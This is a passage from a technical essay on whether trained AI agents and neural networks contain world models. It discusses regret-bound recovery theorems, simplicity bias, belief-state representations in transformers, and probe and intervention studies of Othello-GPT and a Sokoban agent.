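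A blindfolded robot couldn't watch the door to learn how often it opens. To become competent, it would need someone to tell it the frequency or which bets it had won. The theorem covers agents that see very little, but they will have more trouble meeting the regret bound.

Nayebi argues that recovery generally fails under partial observability, because different hidden dynamics can lead to the same observable behaviour. This is compatible with Cifuentes's result, because Nayebi's bets are about what the agent will observe, while Cifuentes's are about hidden states. To score bets about hidden states, an evaluator must be able to check those states. This is feasible for a web agent in a simulated shop whose database the evaluator controls, but much less so for a robot in someone's home.

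### Simpler goals with longer odds

Cifuentes's goals with two sequences, such as "k openings in a row or N failures in a row", require less of an agent than Theorem 1 does. The number of such goals grows exponentially with depth instead of doubly exponentially, and the number the proof uses for each transition is only proportional to N.

With the simpler goals, the error for an optimal agent is at most 2 ln(N + 1)/N, which is 0.092 for N = 100 tries and 0.014 for N = 1,000. When p = 0.5, Theorem 1's bound for an optimal agent is 0.050 for 100 tries and 0.016 for 1,000, so the simpler goals give a better guarantee only beyond about 700 tries.

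By then an agent has almost no chance of achieving the goals. Even 100 failures in a row at the sticky door have a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁶, so nobody could measure an agent's failure rate on such a goal by watching it try. In each of Theorem 1's original bets, by contrast, the better option wins at least half the time. The simpler goals therefore make the theorem's assumption harder to test, although it is formally weaker.

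### Goals in words and time to look around

The theorem's goals are logical formulas, while a language-model agent gets instructions in ordinary language. One can put a bet into words: "Submit this form ten times. Click the logo first if you expect at most three errors, or the menu if you expect more." But an agent that clicks the wrong one may have misread a strange instruction rather than misjudged the error rate. Khetarpal and colleagues describe their tasks as language-conditioned, but their proof treats each task as a sequence of actions and outcomes in temporal logic. Richens and colleagues point to several recent agents that accept temporal-logic goals directly and would be more natural subjects for the recovery algorithm.

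More importantly, real agents, unlike the betting robot, can usually explore their surroundings before committing to a choice. Suppose a robot that knows nothing about the sticky door is allowed 100 test pushes before betting on the next ten. It then assumes that the door will keep opening as often as it did in the test. At r = 2, one of the two closest bets, it chooses wrongly about 16% of the time, and a wrong choice makes its chance of winning 38% lower than the best achievable. Its average shortfall on that bet is about 6%, and on every other bet it is smaller. This robot is quite competent at the modified bets, although its weights contained nothing about this door when it arrived.

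The robot's estimate has to be stored somewhere, but that could be in a notebook or a log file. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a paper on criteria for evaluating language-model agents, reports that the parts of a world model in current systems are usually spread across prompts, weights, databases, tools and the code that controls the agent. Zhu describes web agents, such as WebDreamer, that use a separate simulator to predict the effects of their actions.

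If a network with tools and notes met the regret bound, the theorem would apply to the policy of the whole system. If the tools included a simulator, the system would already contain a world model, so the theorem's conclusion would be unsurprising. To show that the network's weights contain a model, researchers would have to show that the network is still competent without its tools and notes, and without a chance to explore.

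### Why a success rate isn't a regret bound

Agent benchmarks report the share of tasks that an agent completes, but an agent that completes 80% of them could have any failure rate from 0 to 1. If no policy could complete the remaining tasks, the agent's failure rate might be 0. If another policy could complete even one task that this agent always fails, the failure rate is 1, because it depends on the worst goal.

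Even a perfect score on a sample of tasks is evidence only about an agent's average performance. An agent that completes 300 randomly chosen tasks in a row probably fails fewer than 1% of such tasks, but it could still be useless at one outside the sample. Completing a task once is also weak evidence about the chance of completing it again. If the best possible chance of completing a task is 0.5, checking that an agent is within 1% of that means distinguishing 0.5 from 0.495, which takes about 40,000 attempts at that task.

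A high average accuracy can also hide errors at the steps that matter most. Lu and colleagues observe that a realistic web task often depends on a single step, such as logging in, choosing the right version of a product or submitting the checkout form. An agent that predicts almost every page correctly can still fail every task that requires a step it predicts wrongly.

The tests that Khetarpal and colleagues published in February 2026 illustrate how hard it is to derive a regret bound from a score. A simulated robot arm had to move blocks close together. One planner asked a language model to predict the result of any action. Another first asked the language model which actions were feasible and then considered only those. With five blocks, the first planner earned an average reward of 0.79 and the second earned 1.56. With seven, they earned −0.84 and 0.21. The second planner did better,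 but these averages don't show how far it fell short of the best possible policy.

With three blocks, the second planner finished in five steps on average, and a version that received a correct list of feasible actions finished in two. The faster version gives evaluators something closer to a standard, but the failure rate still depends on how they word the goal. The slower planner may not fall short at all if the goal is to bring the blocks together eventually, but it usually fails if the goal is to do so within two steps.

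### Competence at most goals instead of all

Khetarpal and colleagues also prove a recovery theorem that allows the agent to do badly at some goals. They measure the shortfall as the best possible chance of achieving a goal minus the agent's own chance. On a randomly chosen goal, the shortfall may exceed ζ with probability at most η. The theorem yields only a partial model because it covers only "affordances", which are combinations of a situation and an action that roughly produce the intended result, such as closing the gripper when a block is within reach.

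For goals up to depth n, the chance that the error in any of these transition probabilities is φ + ε or more is at most

ρ^(nε)/(1 − ρ), where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(η(1 − η)).

If n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, then φ is 0.055, and the chance of an error above 0.105 is at most 0.0004. But if the agent may do badly at a fifth of the goals, the same formula gives an upper bound above 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To bring the bound below 6%, the error threshold has to rise to 0.255.

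This is closer to what one could hope to show about a real agent, but the proof assumes that the agent's failures at different goals are independent. That assumption fails for the robot that wrongly believes a push works 60% of the time. With ten tries, it chooses the worse bet at r = 3, 4 and 5, all because of that belief. If failures were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, all three would occur together in one case in a million. The assumption therefore nearly rules out an agent with a consistent but wrong model, which is the main alternative that a recovery theorem has to exclude. The theorem still requires a deterministic agent and an environment where every state can be reached from every other.

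### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues drop the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. They first show that if an agent isn't optimal and its choices depend only on the goal and the current state, it fails badly at some sufficiently deep goal. They construct this goal by repeating one at which the agent is less than optimal, with a return to the start each time. If the agent's chance of success in one round is 99% of the best possible, its chance of succeeding in 69 rounds in a row is 0.99⁶⁹, or about half, of the best possible. With enough rounds, this fraction falls below any given level.

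This result rules out a single failure rate below 1 for all depths, but Theorem 1 only requires one for goals up to a fixed depth n. Suppose each round adds four sub-goals. At depth 400 the agent has to complete 100 rounds, and its failure rate on this goal is 0.63. If it does no worse on any other goal of that depth, Theorem 1 still limits the error for the sticky door to 0.054.

The result also leaves out some agents. The proof assumes that the agent handles each round exactly as it would handle the short goal alone. An agent that sees only the goal and the current state can't place the earlier bets properly, because it would have to pull at the closed door to signal "more than r" and then push at the same closed door to make its tries. If it always pushes, it can only signal "at most r", and its failure rate with ten tries is already 0.97. A language-model agent that keeps a record of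 its actions isn't limited in this way. Its errors may well build up over long tasks, but this proof doesn't show that they must.

Lu and colleagues then certify individual transitions with their bets between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. With ten tries and an allowed failure rate of 0.1, the choices of a robot with correct beliefs about the door imply that p is between 0.252 and 0.388. The true value is 0.3, so the transition passes. The choices of the robot that believes p is 0.6 imply a range from 0.519 to 0.660, so the transition fails.

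Without the true value, the procedure couldn't tell these two robots apart. Lu and colleagues also prove a theorem about what can happen without such a check. Suppose an agent falls short by more than a share γ on every goal in some set. An observer can still construct a model of the world in which the agent's failure rate on those goals is at most δ, for some δ below γ. Some transition probability in that model is then wrong by more than

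(γ − δ) × (best possible chance)/((2 − δ)n).

For the mistaken robot's three bad bets, with γ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a lower limit of only about 0.006, while the robot's actual error is 0.3. The limit is very weak, but it supports the general point that making sense of an agent's behaviour isn't the same as recovering the truth.

The filter tests only the agent's first moves, not whether the agent can carry out a bet. An agent within the allowed failure rate will pass, but so will one that chooses well and then fails every attempt. Also, a transition passes only if its true probability lies within the implied range, so the filter itself largely guarantees the low error among certified transitions.

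### Comparing the guarantees

For n = 100, δ = 0.01 and p = 0.5, Theorem 1 limits the error to 0.071, and the bound of Lu and colleagues limits it to 0.008. This comparison overstates the newer bound's advantage, because n is the depth of the goals in Theorem 1 but the number of tries in the newer bound. A bet with 100 tries has a depth of 201, for which Theorem 1 gives 0.050. The sharper result of Richens and colleagues for capable agents gives about 0.030.

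The newer bound is still clearly better here, but by about 1,000 tries the sharper result of Richens and colleagues is equally good. With a failure rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01, even the basic form of Theorem 1 becomes better than the newer bound after about 240 tries.

### How often trained agents pass

Lu and colleagues tested the filter on ten agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from 4,000 random steps, or about 40 for each combination of state and action, and used the estimates to plan. With that many observations, an estimate of a probability of 0.3 would typically be off by about 0.07. The "expected" columns below show how often an error of this size would fall within the filter's range by chance.

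| Tries | Passed, δ = 0.01 | Expected | Passed, δ = 0.1 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26% | 23% | 46% | 43% |
| 100 | 7% | 8% | 29% | 29% |
| 400 | 3% | 4% | 25% | 25% |

The match is close, although the calculation uses a single probability and assumes equal numbers of observations. The match suggests that, for most of the transitions that passed, the agent's sample happened to be representative. The table also shows that the regret bound is hard to meet. With 100 tries, 93% of the tested transitions failed at δ = 0.01, even though these agents planned with an explicit model in a tiny environment.

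The second experiment used a maze of 25 by 25 cells. The agent learned a model from 30,000 random steps, fewer than ten for each combination of cell and action, and planned the shortest route through it. Lu and colleagues ran the filter with δ = 0.1 and 100 tries. They then placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the filter. The agent regularly fetched the key and reached the door by nearly the best route. When it went for the pen and paper, it walked into walls and often got stuck in loops.

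The filter correctly separated the parts of the maze where the agent's model was reliable from those where it wasn't. This would help someone decide where to deploy an agent in a known environment.

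## Whether gradient descent finds a world model

An agent that passed Lu and colleagues' filter at every transition would have a recoverable model of its whole environment, but it could store that model as thousands of unrelated rules. Richens and colleagues' theorem and Nayebi's limit on merging histories hold however an agent was trained, but because they are so general, neither restricts how the agent organises its information.

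The theorems with stronger conclusions about how an agent is organised internally cover only the simplest agents, those whose memories contain nothing unnecessary. Only because of this condition does Wentworth's regulator store exactly the posterior, and do Nayebi's two agents share a representation. Applying these results to a trained network requires premise 5, that training produces such agents.

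The usual training objective doesn't ask for this. *Constrained latent state modeling* (2026) writes the two requirements as separate quantities to minimise. If z is the memory, they are

prediction: −E[log p(future | z)]

minimality: I(z; past).

The first is small when the memory allows good predictions, and the second is small when the memory keeps few bits about the past. A memory that simply copies the past minimizes the first. If networks trained only to predict still end up with compact memories, the cause must be inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others.

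### One shared model or many separate rules

The argument for expecting a world model is that networks have limited capacity and must do varied tasks. A robot that has to open a door, close it, predict its bell and report whether it is locked could learn a separate rule for each task, or it could work out the state of the door once and use the result for all of them. Reusing the state for a new task often takes much less extra capacity than learning another separate rule. Predicting text involves a huge number of tasks, so language models look like good candidates for learning a shared world model.

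But separate rules that fit every training example score just as well as a shared model, and a large network may have room for all of them. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, so a crude rule that helps immediately can become established before the network learns anything more general. Overlapping crude rules may be enough for the situations that occur in training.

### A theorem about the simplest solution

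In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Tianren Zhang, Guanyu Chen and Feng Chen formalize the case for shared models as a theorem. In their framework, hidden variables z, such as whether a door is locked, generate a network's input data x. The data contain all the information in z, but the variables can be thoroughly scrambled. Each task is to compute a function of x. The network has learned the world model if one of its internal representations matches z up to a simple change, such as reordering the variables.

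A network can compute each answer directly from x, or it can recover z first and compute the answer from that. The outputs are identical, so the training data can't favour either. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the network prefers the least complicated solution that fits. To measure complication, they treat every variable as a bit with the value 1 or −1, since computers store everything as bits. Any function of such bits equals exactly one weighted sum of products of its inputs. For example, the larger of two bits is

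max(a, b) = ½ + ½a + ½b − ½ab.

With a = 1 and b = −1, this gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1. The degree of a function is the number of inputs in its longest product, so this one has degree 2.

Suppose a door has three hidden properties. L is 1 if the door is unlocked, B is 1 if its battery is charged, and A is 1 if its alarm is off. A badly designed panel has three lights, x₁ = L × B × A, x₂ = B and x₃ = A. A robot can tell whether the door is unlocked only by multiplying all three lights:

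x₁x₂x₃ = L × B² × A² = L.

The robot trains on the five tasks below, where "L or B" means answering 1 if at least one of L and B is 1.

| Task | Degree when computed from the lights | Degree when computed from L, B and A |
|---|---|---|
| L | 3 | 1 |
| L or B | 3 | 2 |
| L or A | 3 | 2 |
| L and B | 3 | 2 |
| L and A | 3 | 2 |
| Recovering L, B and A | Not needed | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| Total | 15 | 14 |

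For the first task alone, the direct solution requires 3 units and the shared model requires 6. Both require 12 for the first four tasks, and the shared model requires fewer than the direct solution once the fifth is added.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a shared model never reduces complexity for a single task. With several tasks, it is guaranteed to reduce overall complexity if it lowers the tasks' combined complexity by more than d², where d is the number of hidden variables, because recovering those variables adds at most d².

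However, the simplest shared representation needn't consist of the true variables. If the tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible functions of the hidden variables, every representation that preserves the information has the same average complexity. The result changes when simple tasks are more common. Suppose each task is made by choosing a maximum degree k at random, with every value from 1 to d possible, and then choosing a random function of the hidden variables with degree k or less. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest solution recovers the hidden variables, though it may reorder them or swap 1 and −1.

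The proof compares the true variables with a scrambled version. There is a fixed number of functions of degree k or less, so rewriting them in the scrambled variables either turns them into one another or raises the degree of some of them above k. Scrambling therefore never lowers the average cost. For k = 1, it leaves the average cost unchanged only if it does nothing more than reorder the variables or flip their signs.

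This argument needs some tasks of degree 1, in which the robot reports a hidden variable. Li and colleagues would find it unsurprising that a network represents what it has to report. Without such tasks, different representations can have the same average cost. For example, a robot that stored L, L × B and L × A would tie with one that stored L, B and A on tasks of degree up to 2 or 3. Zhang and colleagues construct this example, but expect such ties to be rare when there are more variables.

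The theorem also recovers whichever variables make the tasks simple. If the robot's tasks were mostly simple functions of L, L × B and L × A, the theorem would recover those instead. The tasks in human text may well be simple in terms of the variables people care about, but that is a further claim about the training data.

Architecture matters too, because a function that is simple for one network can be complicated for another. Zhang and colleagues prove that the recovery result still holds if an architecture's building blocks preserve the degree of every function. For some architectures whose building blocks don't, the simplest solution is a scrambled version of the hidden variables.

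Their experiments test this dependence on architecture. Standard networks learned quadratic and cubic curves for inputs between −1 and 1, but predicted poorly when the test range extended from −2 to 2. The errors fell sharply when the researchers replaced a quarter of the units in each layer with units that square their input and another quarter with units that pass it on unchanged. The same change improved a transformer's predictions for falling and colliding balls that were larger and faster than any in training, although both versions had almost no training error. The experiments measured prediction errors and did not test whether the networks had recovered hidden variables. Squaring units also give a network a strong hint when the task is to fit a polynomial or follow a falling ball, whose height depends on the square of the time.

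Most importantly, the theorem describes the solution with the lowest total degree and doesn't model gradient descent. Earlier studies had found that many networks lean towards low-degree functions, which makes it reasonable to assume that training finds this solution. But that assumption is a version of premise 5, so the theorem can't be an argument for premise 5.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

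*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which gradient descent finds a badly organised solution although a well-organised one exists. The networks in it take the position of a pixel and return its colour, so one picture shows a network's entire behaviour. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Over many generations, their choices led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures are practically identical.

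Each internal unit also has a value at every pixel, so its activity forms a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can make the mouth taller or the skull wink. In the trained network, the units form an irregular patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output, and changing the weights produces meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because separate mechanisms do the same job on the two sides, and entangled, because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other.

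Like the three robots that always push, these networks behave alike, so no theorem about policies can distinguish them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that two representations can match on all the observed data but differ on the effects of interventions.

It is unclear how far the result extends to large models. A network that draws one picture is close to the single-task case, in which Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect a shared representation. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network that had to draw more skulls, whether two, eight or trillions, might at some point learn that skulls are symmetric. They doubt that this would help at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little data.

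They also suspect that the order of learning matters. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before the skull did, whereas a language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. It may therefore develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it learns a general method.

The comparison raises a separate problem for premise 5. The most compressed network that draws a skull might have no separate part for opening the mouth, because drawing a single picture doesn't require one. So even if training did produce minimal networks, they might not be organised the way people expect a world model to be.

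### Heuristics that add up to a model

Language models have shown signs of using separate rules for the same kind of problem. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues point out that its correct answers could come from a single method for adding things up or from separate methods that cover more cases.

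They also cite an analysis of a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The network's activations encode the state of the board, but the network seems to compute that state with many narrow rules. One rule applies only when a player has just moved to the square A4 and the next two squares in that row are occupied.

A network can therefore have both a model and a collection of heuristics. The Othello network encodes a model of the state, which it computes using heuristics. The remaining disagreement is about unfamiliar situations, where a general rule would still work but a collection of narrow ones might have gaps. Researchers can look for such gaps with transfer tests, including some that use orbital data.

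### When a network changes its solution

Training can also replace one solution with another that fits the same data. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where whole numbers wrap around after 96. It got at least 99% of its training problems right within 1,000 steps, but for tens of thousands of steps it solved almost none of the problems held back for testing. It reached 99% on those after about 79,000 steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

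The network's accuracy on its training problems had little room to improve, so training accuracy alone can't explain why its solution changed. This run used weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's weights towards zero and is known to speed up grokking. Sheppard and colleagues add a second network that learns to compress the first one's activations, and they train the first network to be easy to compress as well as accurate. When they combined this method with weight decay, the median run generalised in about one-twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone. In the picture-drawing task, gradient descent also found more regular internal patterns when they added the second network.

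These results support part of the case for shared models, because pressure towards regular, compressible activations made the transformer generalise sooner. But the researchers had to add that pressure. Fitting the training data doesn't by itself show whether a network is at step 1,000 or step 79,000.

### Beliefs with a predictable shape

A separate line of research predicts what a network's internal state should look like before anyone examines it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, began with processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An ideal predictor keeps a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each symbol x:

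new belief = bT(x) / (sum of the entries of bT(x)).

Here b is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T(x) is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability that the process emits x and moves from the first state to the second.

One of their examples is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose an observer joins at an unknown point. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit, in which case another 0 follows, or the start of a new cycle, in which case a 1 follows. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the observer's beliefs about the process's position in the cycle differ. If the next symbol is a 1, an observer who first saw 0 and then 1 knows that a 0 will follow, while for one who first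 saw 1 and then 0, both symbols are again equally likely.

Training a network to predict just the next symbol therefore favors keeping distinctions that don't affect that symbol, because they may affect a later one. For recurrent networks, which carry a single state forward, Shai and colleagues derive the need to keep these distinctions from an existing theorem. They treat it as a hypothesis for transformers.

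With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the triangle. The mapped activations formed the predicted fractal, even for activations they hadn't used to fit the map. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it collapsed when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

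In another process, many different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The transformer still represented these beliefs differently, but spread the information over several layers. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them, whereas differences in next-symbol probabilities explained 31%.

Perfect prediction doesn't require this linear arrangement, because a transformer with hand-chosen weights solved the second process perfectly without it. The arrangement is therefore evidence about what gradient descent tends to find. Theorems about every competent agent can't provide that evidence. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that recurrent networks have the arrangement too. But these experiments don't show that the networks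 are minimal, because the linear map ignores anything else in the activations. The processes had only three to five hidden states, and the 2024 study didn't test whether the transformers used the beliefs.

### Compact representations with room to spare

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether training favours compact solutions. They combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and gave every combination of their outputs its own symbol. The transformer received only these symbols, with nothing to indicate that each one stood for five outputs. A joint belief about all five processes takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers. Five separate beliefs take two numbers each, or 10 in total, and lose no information as long as the processes are independent.

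During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in activations fell to about 10, compared with 135 for the joint representation. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for all 242 numbers, but networks with 480 gave similar results. The networks were trained only to predict the next symbol, without weight decay. Neither a shortage of dimensions nor an explicit penalty can explain the compact result, so this is good evidence for a bias of the kind premise 5 requires.

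However, this bias differs somewhat from the one in the theorems. When the researchers added dependencies that separate beliefs can't capture, the transformers still learned separate beliefs first, losing some accuracy, and only gradually used more dimensions. Wentworth's minimal memory never reduces performance, but a network whose training ended early could leave out real connections between parts of its world.

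### Belief states in language models

All these networks learned from artificial data made for the experiment. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues looked for belief states in six openly available language models without training them further. They prompted each model with 20,000 symbols from each of 40 hidden processes, one process at a time, and fitted linear probes to the activations. At the best layer, the probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the ideal beliefs.

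They also intervened by replacing the belief in the last ten positions with the belief that a different sequence would produce, and the model's next prediction shifted to match. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. By the standard used for the other networks here, the language model has and uses a model of the process's state, which it built while reading the prompt.

A heuristic could still explain much of the behaviour. Qwen3.5-9B, the model studied most closely, typically predicted symbols about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last three to five symbols. Its activations contained more information than its predictions reflected. For most processes, they also tracked beliefs better than expected if the model had learned only how each symbol depends on the previous one. But even sequences without longer-range structure produced surprisingly high probe scores for three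 of the four types of process.

Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results may not hold for other processes. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which studies interacting agents, points out that researchers in this kind of work generally specify the process and calculate its belief states in advance, so they know what to look for. Nobody can do this for all human text. The intervention is also limited, because changing a belief usually changes the probabilities of the next symbol. Balcells and colleagues could separately alter the part of the belief that doesn't affect those probabilities and detect the change in later layers, but they couldn't establish whether it affected the model's predictions further ahead.

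## Experiments that look for world models in trained networks

Balcells and colleagues read beliefs from language models' activations, then changed those beliefs and checked whether the models' predictions changed to match. Combining a probe with an intervention in this way became popular after a 2022 study of a much smaller network that had learned the board game Othello.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

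In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of the discs, which may have changed many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello games written as lists of squares. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. After one version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether the network had just memorised games, they trained another version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible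 opening moves. On games that did begin with C5, its error rate was 0.02%.

This rules out memorised games, but the network could still be using rules of thumb. The researchers therefore trained probes to predict from a layer's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of activations, while a nonlinear probe also has a small hidden layer. The lowest error rates across all layers were as follows:

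| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

An error rate of 1.7% is about one wrong square per board.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output was a board with one disc changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missed legal moves and illegal predictions as errors. The average was 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. For 1,000 other boards, which legal play can't produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network can't have learned from its training games how to respond to impossible boards, so this is good evidence that it works out legal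 moves from its record of the board.

The researchers had to repeat each edit in several successive layers. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour because it still had access to information from before the edit.

Othello-GPT therefore encodes a model of the board's state and uses it. The version trained on championship games has a less accurate model, perhaps because it learned to imitate strong play, which could depend on only part of the board. But it was also trained on less than a hundredth as many games, so the comparison doesn't show that learning to play well weakens a world model.

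### What a probe might add

A probe is also a trained model, so a correct reading could come from the probe's own calculations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility for Othello-GPT, because only the nonlinear probes worked well in the original study. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that methods using labelled examples can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two combined.

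In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in a vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained probes to report it from a language model's activations. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that reports them correctly must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang compared the probes' accuracy on this control task with their accuracy on a real one, identifying parts of speech. Linear and nonlinear probes did about equally well on the real task, but the nonlinear ones were much better at learning arbitrary labels. Success with a linear probe is therefore better evidence of what the network has learned.

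The Othello study also uses a different control, an untrained network, which keeps the probe and the task the same but removes everything the network learned. The nonlinear probe's error rate is 1.7% on the trained network and at least 25.4% on the untrained one, so the probe alone can't explain the low error. A probe can still recover some information from the untrained network's activations, because a square is occupied exactly when it appears in the list of moves or is one of the four central squares. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standard excludes anything a probe could read just as simply from the input. By that standard, information about which squares are occupied wouldn't count as a learned world model, but information about the colours of the discs could.

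Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

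colour = m × t.

No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe for colour can fail even when both quantities are easy to read. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to report ownership instead, accuracy in the best layer rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, which is about one wrong square in every four boards. The network had done most of the calculation, and the earlier nonlinear probes had only combined ownership with whose turn it was.

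Knowing the right variables also made the interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a fixed vector, scaled to a chosen strength, to the activations in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc in the same way left 0.02.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' representations to the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, which needs no labelled pairs of activations and boards. They found that the models had learned very similar board features. These results reduce the worry that the researchers' labels created the world model, although accurate matching is evidence only that the networks encode a world model, not that they use it.

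### A board model alongside shortcuts

In networks trained on Othello, Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer in which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest in which the network's top predictions were all legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, the legal predictions sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The usual account of these networks is therefore incomplete. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes that account as a two-step procedure, in which the network updates its board and then uses the board to find legal moves.

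When few squares are empty, a simpler rule may be enough. For example, an empty square surrounded by the opponent's discs is likely to be a legal move. Yet editing the network's board model still worked in 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network apparently uses its board model and shortcuts at the same time. A successful intervention shows that a model contributes to a network's behaviour, but doesn't rule out that other mechanisms contribute too.

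The Othello experiments provide less evidence about dynamics. Othello-GPT encodes which discs the latest move flipped. A linear probe for these flips reached 97% on the F1 score, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms. When the researchers removed the signal for one flipped disc, the predictions largely changed to fit, averaging 0.486 errors instead of 1.686. But this information concerns a move that has already happened. To find a transition function, researchers would need to read from the network the board that would follow each possible next move, including moves to which the network assigns low probability.

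### Do interventions assume what they set out to prove?

Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes must have a causal model. Richens and colleagues therefore argue that requiring consistent behaviour under intervention presupposes such a model, which is the basis for their warning about circular reasoning mentioned earlier.

But the Othello researchers measured how the network responded, and the result could have been different. If the board could be read from the network but the network didn't use it, the edited network would have kept its original predictions and made about 2.7 errors per case. Passing the test does imply that the network uses a model, as a test of this kind should.

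The 2024 theorem also requires more than the Othello test does, because it concerns an agent that adapts to changes in how variables in its environment affect one another. Changing one disc in the network's record of the board only gives it a different position. A network could find the legal moves in every altered position without representing the rule that trapped discs change colour.

The choice of edits poses a more practical risk. Researchers decide which layers to change and how strongly, and Li, Hopkins and colleagues report the starting layer that gave the best result. If someone tries enough settings and keeps whichever one produces the expected behaviour, part of the match comes from the search. Choosing among a few layers can't explain a drop from an average of 2.68 errors to 0.12 over 1,000 cases, but choosing among thousands of candidate edits in a large language model could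 affect the result. Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing settings on one group of cases, testing them on another, and comparing the results with random edits of the same size.

### A plan inside a model-free agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of the future in an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. The agent was a recurrent network that ran several internal steps before each move. Nobody had given it a model of the game or trained it to predict one.

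The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the puzzle, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Together these predictions describe a planned route for the agent and the boxes. The researchers could decode such plans from the network's activations, and the plans developed over its internal steps. By writing a different route into the activations, they could steer the agent along it, even when a shorter route was available. During training, the plans appeared at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra internal steps before moving.

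Of these experiments, the Sokoban experiment comes closest to the popular picture of an agent that tries out decisions internally. The agent represents consequences of its actions before they happen, and those representations affect what it does. However, a plan covers only the actions the agent intends to take, and predicting those requires knowledge of its own habits as well as of the puzzle. To show that the agent has a general model of Sokoban's dynamics, researchers would also need to find predictions about moves that it considers and rejects.

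The recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues gives no reason to expect this result. The theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other, which isn't true in Sokoban, and it doesn't cover how an agent chooses its actions. The experiment supports a stronger claim about this one agent than the theorem could support about any agent.

### Changing what an agent sees

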